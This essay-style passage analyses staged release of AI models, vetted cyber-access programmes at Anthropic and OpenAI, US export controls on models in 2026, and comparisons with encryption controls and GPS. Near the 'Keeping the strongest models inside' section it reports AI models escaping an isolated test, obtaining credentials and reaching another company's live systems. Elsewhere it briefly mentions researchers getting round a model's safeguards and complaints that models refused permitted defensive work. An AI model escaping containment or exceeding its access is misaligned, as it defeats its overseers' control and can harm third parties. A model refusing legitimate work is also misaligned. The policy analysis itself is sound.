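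Their rule stops researchers from using one another as an excuse, but it works only if enough of them follow it. The flu papers were a favourable case because the US government had funded both teams, and both had submitted their papers to leading journals that were willing to wait for the board's advice. But *The Progressive* had no influence over the newspaper that printed Hansen's letter, and a researcher who keeps quiet about a software flaw has no influence over the thousands of strangers who may be looking for it.

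## Releasing AI models in stages and to vetted users

The company that trains a new AI model starts with more control than the finder of a software flaw, because nobody else has a copy of the model. It can publish the model's weights, sell access over the internet or keep the model to itself. It can widen access later, but it cannot take back weights that people have downloaded. AI developers took much of their thinking about this choice from vulnerability disclosure, beginning with OpenAI in 2019.

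### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that it had trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. GPT-2 could continue a prompt with a page of plausible text, although it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes OpenAI's release plan as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse.

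In May OpenAI settled on a staged release, which means publishing larger and larger versions of a model and watching how people use each one before releasing the next. The versions had 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and finally, in November, 1.5 billion weights. Meanwhile a few universities studied the unreleased model. Researchers at Cornell tested whether people believed its articles, and a group at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt it to write propaganda.

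OpenAI knew that others could reproduce GPT-2, but it hoped to limit who did so first and to give researchers time to discuss the dangers. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, independent researcher Connor Leahy announced that he would release his version in defiance of OpenAI, but later changed his mind.

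Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen did release theirs. They were master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling, and they used about $50,000 worth of computing. They adapted the code of Grover, the fake-news model, whose developers had published it but held back the largest version of the model. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that delaying release protects nobody if so many people can copy the model, and that large models help people detect fake text. Gokaslan also told Shevlane and Dafoe that researchers often delay publishing a software flaw for only about a month, while OpenAI was taking several months.

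However, that month gives a software maker time to write a patch, and nobody could write one for GPT-2. The closest equivalent was a program that recognised the model's text. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of it. But if a website receives 10,000 articles, 100 of them machine-written, a detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds will catch 95 of the machine-written ones and wrongly flag 495 written by people. OpenAI thought a detector would probably need to be right at least 99.9% of the time.

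When OpenAI released the full model in November, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", though it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. The students' version was already available by then, so the delay probably did very little to prevent misuse. The lack of strong evidence suggests instead that OpenAI had overestimated the danger.

Many researchers had been sceptical from the start. Jeremy Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described a largely negative reaction from academics, who thought the model was nothing special and OpenAI was after publicity. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had helped build Grover and had also released it in stages, praised the gradual approach in MIT Technology Review but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, argued that the field would one day need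 examples of how to handle dangerous research, and that somebody had to create them. OpenAI had some success in setting an example, since other developers copied staged release within months.

### Anthropic's vetted access

The danger was much easier to demonstrate in 2026, because Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws that software makers then patched. On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named the first partners to receive the model, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but it hoped to release models of similar ability once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

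In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It chose them largely because of how much damage an attack on them could do. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, which was the same model as the new Mythos 5 but with more safeguards. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Anthropic routed questions about subjects such as hacking and biology to a different model, Opus 4.8. Organisations that already had Mythos Preview got Mythos 5. A US government directive interrupted access to both models that month, but Anthropic has kept the arrangement. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes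 the current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, as the same underlying model.

Anthropic therefore now uses vetting to decide how many of the safeguards apply to a customer, rather than who gets its best model. The public version somewhat resembles the export-grade browsers of the 1990s, which were ordinary browsers with shorter encryption keys. But Anthropic limits only certain uses, and it can lift the limits for an approved customer without sending out new software.

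Anthropic has also tried giving people a model's results without direct access to the model. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), it explained that business customers could now have Mythos 5 scan their code. They receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, but they cannot ask the model for an exploit. The list would still help an attacker, so the method depends on customers scanning only their own code.

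In October Anthropic opened its Mythos models to applicants at three levels. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the conditions:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Checking reported flaws, analysing malicious software, responding to attacks | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
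| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| What they must show | Identity, the work they do, basic account security | Also evidence of skill, such as certified testers or an accreditation | Also why Red Team Access is not enough |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None, because the US government takes part in the review |

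Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, the mass destruction of data and several other activities at every level of access. It normally records what users do so it can look for misuse. It also requires secure accounts, because anyone who stole an approved user's login would get that user's version of the model.

### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI had started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. That spring, OpenAI was less selective than Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's several levels of identity checks with Anthropic's short list of organisations.

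OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) showed what each level of access allowed, using a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. When a user asked for a working exploit, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but refused to try the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only a small group of defenders could use, wrote a program to run the exploit on a live website and used the program to break into a test server.

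OpenAI had trained the restricted model mainly to refuse less, and did not mean it to be much more capable than the public one. That changed in August, when OpenAI delayed its next general model, Astra, because it had shown critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI also divided its programme, by then called Daybreak, into a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier that also covers offensive work such as penetration testing.

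On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security, to selected members of the Red tier. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders* (2026) reports that the model wrote working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for an earlier OpenAI model using the same testing software. OpenAI rated the new model's hacking ability "Critical" under its own safety rules, up from "High" for the previous Cyber model.

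### An embargo without a patch

Once a maker patches a flaw and its customers install the patch, knowledge of the flaw loses most of its value. A company that withholds a model has no single maker to notify and no fix to wait for that would make the model harmless. Its partners can patch each flaw the model finds, but the model can go on to find others, including some in code not yet written.

Anthropic also set no deadline for releasing Mythos Preview, although it gave software makers one for each flaw. It promised only to report publicly on the project within 90 days. A release deadline would have made little sense, because the company did not know when its safeguards would be ready.

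Safeguards are the closest equivalent to a patch, but they protect only one company's product. Fable 5's refusals don't stop a criminal from using another company's model. Withholding a model therefore keeps its capabilities from criminals only until someone else trains a similar one, much as keeping a flaw secret protects users only until someone else finds it.

This happened very quickly among the leading companies. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and at least one, OpenAI, already did. Happe and colleagues describe GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, as having comparable abilities, and The Decoder reported in May that GPT-5.5-Cyber was roughly on par with Mythos in attack benchmarks. Because OpenAI restricted its model too, defenders kept much of their head start. They would lose more of it once a similar model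 was available to download, since nobody can vet people who run a model on their own computers.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best public measurement is a joint assessment by Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published on 23 July 2026. They tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises the results. On ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for 41 recent flaws in a browser component, Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. The two bodies also tested it on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

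| | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws, out of 41, exploited to run any code the attacker chose | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through the network attack | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Completed network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

With only 41 tasks, the eight-point improvement on ExploitBench could partly be chance, but the difference between 0 and 20 is much too large to be explained that way. Kimi K3 was clearly behind at exploiting browsers, but it could sometimes complete an entire attack on a weakly defended network, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts.

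The length of the head start depends on the test. Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step network attack, apparently the same one, by April. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, about three and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The head start on that test was therefore not much longer than the 90 days usually allowed for fixing a single flaw, though it had not yet ended on browser exploits.

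The institutes had sensibly switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but most criminals cannot do this. A criminal may have to choose between a stronger closed model that refuses and a weaker open model that complies, so the open model can be more dangerous in practice.

A weaker model can also make up for some failures by trying repeatedly, because each attempt is cheap. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which put the cost of a full attempt at a simulated company attack at about £65. No public model had completed that attack at the time. The agency noted that the models' attacks tended to be fairly easy to detect, which helps organisations that monitor their networks.

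The closed models have also kept improving, as the jump from 166 to 948 Linux exploits shows. This does not necessarily restore the defenders' protection, because an attacker needs only a model good enough for the target. But defenders need to fix only what the weaker model will be able to exploit when it arrives, rather than everything the strongest model can find.

Defenders probably did not fix enough flaws in time. In June Anthropic already described checking, reporting and patching flaws as the bottleneck, and by November it knew of patches for only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported. Three security organisations concluded in a joint report, quoted by CyberScoop, that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. The partners may have repaired their own products faster than volunteers could repair open-source projects, so the head start may have helped some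 defenders much more than others.

### Favouritism, refusals and marketing

O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that restricting the model gives large companies a useful head start. But he objects that these companies rely on open-source projects that cannot afford the same access and whose maintainers have to deal with reports from everyone else's tools.

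Anthropic has answered part of this complaint. A maintainer with a paid subscription can apply for Defense Access as an individual by showing a passport or other identity document, and may have to take a selfie. The company has also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source projects, partly for patching, which is probably where maintainers need the most help. OpenAI gives selected maintainers its own tool for finding and fixing flaws, but neither company can easily give volunteers more time for the work.

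The early selection also looked like favouritism. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Some of the first partners, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so early access could help them against competitors as well as attackers. Anthropic could reply that some organisations had to get access first, and that patching widely used software protects the most people.

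The published conditions leave less room for lobbying, but they still favour established firms. A recognised accreditation is enough to qualify a testing company for Red Team Access. A company without one must have been in business for a year, employ at least two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The judges in Bernstein's case objected to licensing rules that allowed no appeal to a court. A private company does not owe its customers that kind of review, though Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days.

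Defenders have also complained about refusals. Axios reported in August that the leading models often refused requests from many of them, and Anthropic warns that even approved users may find some permitted work blocked. Export controls on encryption burdened law-abiding users in much the same way.

Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that some warnings about dangerous models are partly marketing by companies that need enormous investment. That criticism fits GPT-2 better than the 2026 models, because the feared misuse of GPT-2 never became apparent. The hacking abilities of the 2026 models are real. Government institutes have tested them, and GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity. But a company can profit from a true warning, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is restricting a model for longer than safety requires.

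### Reporting a capability before release

Anthropic discussed Mythos Preview with American officials before announcing it, but chose the partners itself. A June 2024 proposal, modelled on how CERT/CC handles software flaws, would give the government a more formal role. Congress would name a coordinator to receive reports of dangerous capabilities. AI companies would have to report some capabilities, and outside researchers could report others voluntarily. The coordinator would pass important reports to the agencies responsible for each danger, so that they could prepare before the public learned of the capability.

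For hacking, officials could arrange for the operators of power grids or hospitals to use the model first. Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse, already does something similar with individual flaws. Reporting a capability would be harder than reporting a flaw, because the people involved would first have to agree on what counts as a capability. Many experts consulted for the proposal thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. With vague definitions, companies worried about liability might report almost everything, while others might report too little.

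The proposal fits biology less well. If a model became able to help design a pathogen, governments might need years to develop and distribute countermeasures, and no company has held back a model for nearly that long. An early report would still be useful, but officials might have to ask the company not to release the capability at all.

A coordinator would also have to decide who gets early access and would face the same lobbying as Anthropic, but it would at least answer to the public. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body with members from business and government might eventually take over projects like Glasswing.

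### Keeping the strongest models inside

A company that doubted even vetted access was safe could keep its strongest models for its own staff, who could still use them for research and programming. The company would then not have to judge applications from strangers.

Keeping the models permanently internal would prevent outsiders from misusing them as long as nobody stole the weights. But it would also deprive defenders of the head start that had justified withholding Mythos Preview. If a rival later released a similar model, nobody outside the company would have had time to prepare. In that respect, a permanently internal model would be like EternalBlue, which the NSA kept for its own use until thieves took it.

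Keeping a model internal does not prevent accidents either. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models had escaped from a test environment that it believed was isolated. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. The models obtained credentials, found an unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who set up the test rather than any intention of the models, and argue that rules about public release would not have addressed the failure.

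## Export controls on AI models

Until June 2026, AI companies largely decided who could use their strongest models. Then the US Commerce Department used export law to overrule Anthropic's decisions about two of its models. The department had written an export rule for AI models once before, in January 2025, but no company ever had to comply with it.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that now licenses dual-use exports, issued that rule a week before President Biden left office. Most of it concerned the advanced chips that companies use to train AI models, but it also created an export category for model weights. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS warned that AI models could help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons, and could support hacking and mass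 surveillance. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's guide, *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), the agency worried especially about weights because anyone with a copy can instantly send it anywhere in the world.

Officials decided which models were advanced enough to control by the amount of computing used to train them, and set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A chip that did 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that many, and 10,000 such chips would take about four months.

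The rule divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners could share weights almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could not receive them. Most countries were in the third group. American and allied companies could send weights to these countries without a licence if the recipient stored them in a facility that met American security standards. The bureau also claimed control over closed models that foreign companies trained abroad, if the training used chips covered by American rules.

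The American control exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. These exemptions took more account of foreign availability than the encryption rules had. The limit on closed models would have risen whenever a company, including a Chinese one, published an open-weight model more powerful than the existing ones, whereas the 40-bit limit on encryption keys stayed the same while computers got faster.

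The rule restricted copies of a model's weights but not use of the model over the internet. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau had said that letting foreigners use software remotely did not count as exporting it, as long as the company handed over no technology or source code. Cloud-computing companies relied heavily on these opinions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's guide *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

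Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The bureau told its staff not to enforce the rule but left the text in the regulations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a new rule removed most of that text, including the category for weights, on 19 November 2026.

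### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the executive order that led to Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for AI-discovered flaws. The order also directed officials to design a voluntary review of new models. A developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which officials would help choose. The NSA's director would decide which models' hacking abilities were advanced enough to qualify. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

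Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist.

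The dispute over Fable 5 began when researchers at Amazon reported finding a way round some of its safeguards. Fortune (2026) describes an ultimatum from the government on Friday 12 June and frantic calls between Anthropic and the White House. Anthropic argued that other available models could do the same things, but officials thought the capabilities were dangerous.

A letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in Bloomberg, 2026). The requirement covered foreign citizens living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

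He had sent an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. He gave two legal grounds. One was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies, which the department had never used before, according to an expert Reuters consulted. The other was a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

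The fear of foreign intelligence services had some basis. Anthropic had disclosed in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding tool to spy on about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the tool had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work. But Mayer Brown found no precedent for using a rule about particular countries' intelligence services to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. The letter was also new in treating an AI model itself as controlled technology and remote use of it as an export.

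Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company said it would obey but objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. It argued that no company could release a new model if officials applied the same standard to every developer. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law with a clear, fair process based on technical facts.

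Anthropic wanted its products back on sale, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed a letter supporting its position that weekend. Outsiders could test Anthropic's claim but not the government's, because Lutnick's letter gave no details of the evidence.

On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026) to ask whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 law, and whether other models had the same capability, including open-weight models that remained in public use. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, answered some of their questions at a House hearing in July. He said no interagency review had taken place, because a letter of this kind did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). He also said the government had assessed the risks itself, and that another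 part of the Commerce Department did such work.

### Exemptions and conditions

Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. He could change the list "at any time". The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

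Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. The order is understandable because Mythos 5 had only a small number of known users, whereas Anthropic could not identify all of Fable 5's users. The approved organisations were American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure, and Anthropic's foreign partners had to wait.

On the same day, OpenAI announced that only government-approved customers could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol for the time being. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited access at the administration's request. The restrictions on Anthropic's models had probably made a formal order unnecessary.

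Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both Anthropic models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary, his letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and tell it about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He did not say what would count as either, and he gave the company no right to a hearing or an appeal.

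Anthropic described its side of the agreement in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It promised government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and offered staff and computing power for joint research. It had also made Fable 5's safeguards stricter, so they would block more harmless coding requests. By then it had published tests in which weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report.

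Fable 5 returned to users around the world on 1 July, but Mythos 5 did not. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to anyone, yet an informal control remained. The company was still working with the government on when its other American and foreign partners could regain access to the model.

### From letters to a voluntary review

The review that Trump had ordered in June was ready in early August. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that it applies to closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and mainly affects Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Developers take part voluntarily, but industry executives thought it risky to decline. Kessler had encouraged that view in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the review.

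The review is hard for outsiders to judge. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued in September to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

American open-weight models are exempt, even though a check before release matters more for them than for a model like Fable 5. Nobody can withdraw a model that people have downloaded. The administration may have wanted to help American developers compete with Chinese ones, which publish many of the leading open models. Export rules have also traditionally exempted published information, and a ban on publishing weights would raise free-speech questions that a restriction on an online service mostly avoids.

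The rule of 19 November 2026 restricts computing power instead of models. Chinese companies that cannot buy advanced American chips can rent them in data centres abroad, so exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is roughly the combined power of 760 Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip from 2022. The rule also requires licences for many chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials fear that buyers will pass the chips on.

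The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to stop companies from using remote computing to get round existing controls. The rule also deleted the only export category for model weights. Commerce could still send another letter like Lutnick's, but at the beginning of December it had no published rule specifying which models would need a licence.

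Commerce's authority to send such a letter was also in doubt. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, had sued in June, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his powers. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control remote access to technology. Mayer Brown reads the bill as evidence that the department did not already have this power. The bill alone is weak evidence, because Congress sometimes passes laws only to remove doubt, but the bureau's own advisory opinions support the same conclusion.

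In July members of both parties introduced a different kind of bill, prompted by the escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm". Such a law would address the danger directly, whereas in June the government had to describe its worry about a model's hacking abilities as a worry about foreigners.

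### How well the encryption comparison holds

Opponents of export controls on AI models can point to what went wrong with export controls on encryption in the 1990s. Software spread across borders despite the rules, foreign suppliers won customers from American ones, and law-abiding people had weaker protection. Supporters reply that AI models are different because a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, and few others can train a rival while chips are scarce. They add that even a short delay gives defenders time to prepare.

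The supporters are right that a hosted model can be shut off. Nobody could have recalled PGP once people abroad had copied it, but Fable 5 was removed within hours from a service that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A company that hosts its own model can also watch for misuse, which is how Anthropic detected the espionage campaign of 2025.

This applies only while the company keeps the weights to itself. Neither the American nor the Chinese government can recall an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, and the same could become true of a closed model if someone stole its weights.

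The restriction also cut off Americans. The encryption rules of the 1990s left them with weaker products, but in June 2026 they lost access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 altogether because Anthropic could not tell them from foreigners. Passport checks might have solved this, but they would be expensive and intrusive for so many people. Businesses had a similar problem with their own staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to trace every tool that might pass a foreign employee's request to one of the models, including sales software and automatic agents.

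Foreign competition is harder to assess. Dozens of countries made encryption products in the 1990s, but advanced AI has far fewer suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the leading systems. A customer who stops using American models will have few alternatives. There are no good figures on how many customers left because of the June order, and 18 days was probably too short for most to change supplier.

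Scarce chips make it difficult to train a model but do not prevent people from copying its weights afterwards. One capable foreign developer that publishes its weights can therefore supply everyone else. Users still need powerful equipment to run the largest models. At one byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fill the memory of 175 laptops with 16 gigabytes apiece. A criminal group could rent that much computing power, though it would be expensive.

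Whether a foreign equivalent existed in June depends on what the government wanted to restrict. Anthropic's tests suggest that foreigners could already get the abilities described in Amazon's report from a Chinese model. They could not get all of Mythos 5's abilities, and even Kimi K3 remained well behind the best closed models at exploiting browsers. Export controls could therefore have delayed foreign access to Mythos 5's full capabilities, but probably not to the abilities in Amazon's report.

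Suspending Mythos 5 hurt defenders and took nothing away from ordinary criminals, because only vetted organisations had access to it and they used it to protect their systems. The government could argue that a foreign intelligence service might have gained access to the model through one of those organisations. But it lifted the restriction on many American defenders within two weeks, which suggests that it did not think for long that this risk outweighed the benefit. In the meantime, hospitals, banks and software makers could still use weaker models.

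The argument about delay therefore depends on who has the tool while others wait. Slowing the spread of encryption helped the NSA directly, whereas slowing the spread of a model that finds software flaws helps mainly if defenders can use it first. The order of 12 June prevented that, though it gave Anthropic time to change its safeguards and the government time to extract commitments from the company. The voluntary review suits this purpose better because it allows trusted partners to receive a model early. But the executive order does not specify how long their head start should last, and few of the flaws Anthropic reported in 2026 had patches by November.

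Export controls on AI models most resemble the encryption controls of the 1990s in their procedure. Encryption companies learned to settle matters with the NSA before applying for a licence, and AI companies now have a similar reason to reach an understanding with officials privately. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that applied to everyone.

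Kessler told the same hearing that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. A letter can deal with an urgent danger faster than a published rule, but developers cannot plan for a standard they have not seen. Those with poor relations with the administration also have reason to fear that officials will apply the standard more strictly to them.

### Satellite navigation

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is in some ways a better precedent for a model like Fable 5. The US military runs the satellites, so it can alter or withdraw the signal at its source. From 1990 it deliberately added errors to the civilian signal, a practice it called Selective Availability. A civilian receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres, while American and allied forces had equipment that removed the errors. Anthropic similarly offers a limited model to the public and a fuller one to approved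 users.

Selective Availability did not work very well. A ground station that knew its position could measure the errors in the signal and broadcast corrections to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard ran such a service, so one part of the government was correcting errors that another part had introduced. During the Gulf War of 1991 the military switched the errors off, because it was short of military receivers and many of its troops were using civilian ones. President Clinton ended the practice in May 2000, saying that the United States could now deny the signal in a particular region instead.

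By then Europe was planning Galileo, its own system under civilian control. The European Commission proposed it in 1999, and governments approved its development in March 2002 despite American objections. The civilian GPS signal had improved almost two years before the approval, which suggests that its errors were not the governments' main concern. A foreign military could still turn GPS off, and the governments also wanted the contracts and technology for European companies.

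China began its BeiDou programme in 1994. A retired Chinese officer later claimed that China had lost track of missiles it fired near Taiwan in 1996 because the United States had interfered with GPS. Nobody has confirmed this, and the programme was already two years old by then. China would probably have wanted its own system anyway, to avoid relying on a likely enemy's signal to guide its missiles. But the American ability to deny GPS made the spending much easier to justify.

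Europe's Galileo offered its first services in December 2016, 17 years after it was proposed, and had by then cost more than €10 billion. China's BeiDou did not cover the whole world until 2020. GPS is still used everywhere, and the United States kept its lead for a long time, but it can no longer deprive Europe or China of satellite navigation by switching off GPS.

| | Encryption program | GPS signal | AI model served online | Open-weight AI model |
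|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier take it back? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| What it takes to build a rival | A few programmers | Satellites and ground stations | Thousands of scarce chips | The same, but anyone can copy an existing model |
| What it takes to use it | An ordinary computer | A cheap receiver | An internet connection | Many chips, for the largest models |

### Have allies reacted in the same way?

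The June order gave allies at least as much reason to worry as Selective Availability had. The GPS errors affected foreigners and Americans alike and left everyone with a usable signal, whereas the order was aimed at foreigners and made no distinction between Canada and China. It went further than the 2025 rule, which the administration had criticised for treating friendly countries as second-tier. Woodward and Rogoyski, writing from Britain two months later, point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy in their contracts. When the government restored access to some organisations, it started with American ones.

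Six months is too soon to expect anything like Galileo, and there is little evidence so far of an official reaction. Several governments were already supporting national AI programmes before June, so the wish for independence came before the order, though the order probably strengthened it.

Woodward and Rogoyski think that most countries should not try to train their own leading models. The cost of training one grows 2 to 3.5 times every year. At that rate, it would be 32 to 525 times as high after five years. Europe could pay for Galileo's satellites and then use them for a decade or more, but a country that trained a leading AI model would soon have to train a better one to keep up.

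Woodward and Rogoyski recommend several cheaper measures instead. Allies could negotiate guarantees of access with the United States, run models on computers in their own countries, share development costs with their neighbours, and keep open-weight models as a reserve. They should also continue basic security work, since most successful break-ins still exploit ordinary failings such as unpatched software. For that reason, Woodward and Rogoyski see dependence on American models more as a growing danger than an immediate one.

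AI differs from satellite navigation mainly in that governments can fall back on open-weight models. In 2002 a European government that distrusted GPS had to wait for someone to build another system, but one that distrusts American AI companies today can download a substitute. The substitute will be weaker than the best American models and may well be Chinese. The government could keep using its copy whatever happened in Washington or Beijing, but if the model were Chinese, it would depend on a Chinese company to publish the next version.
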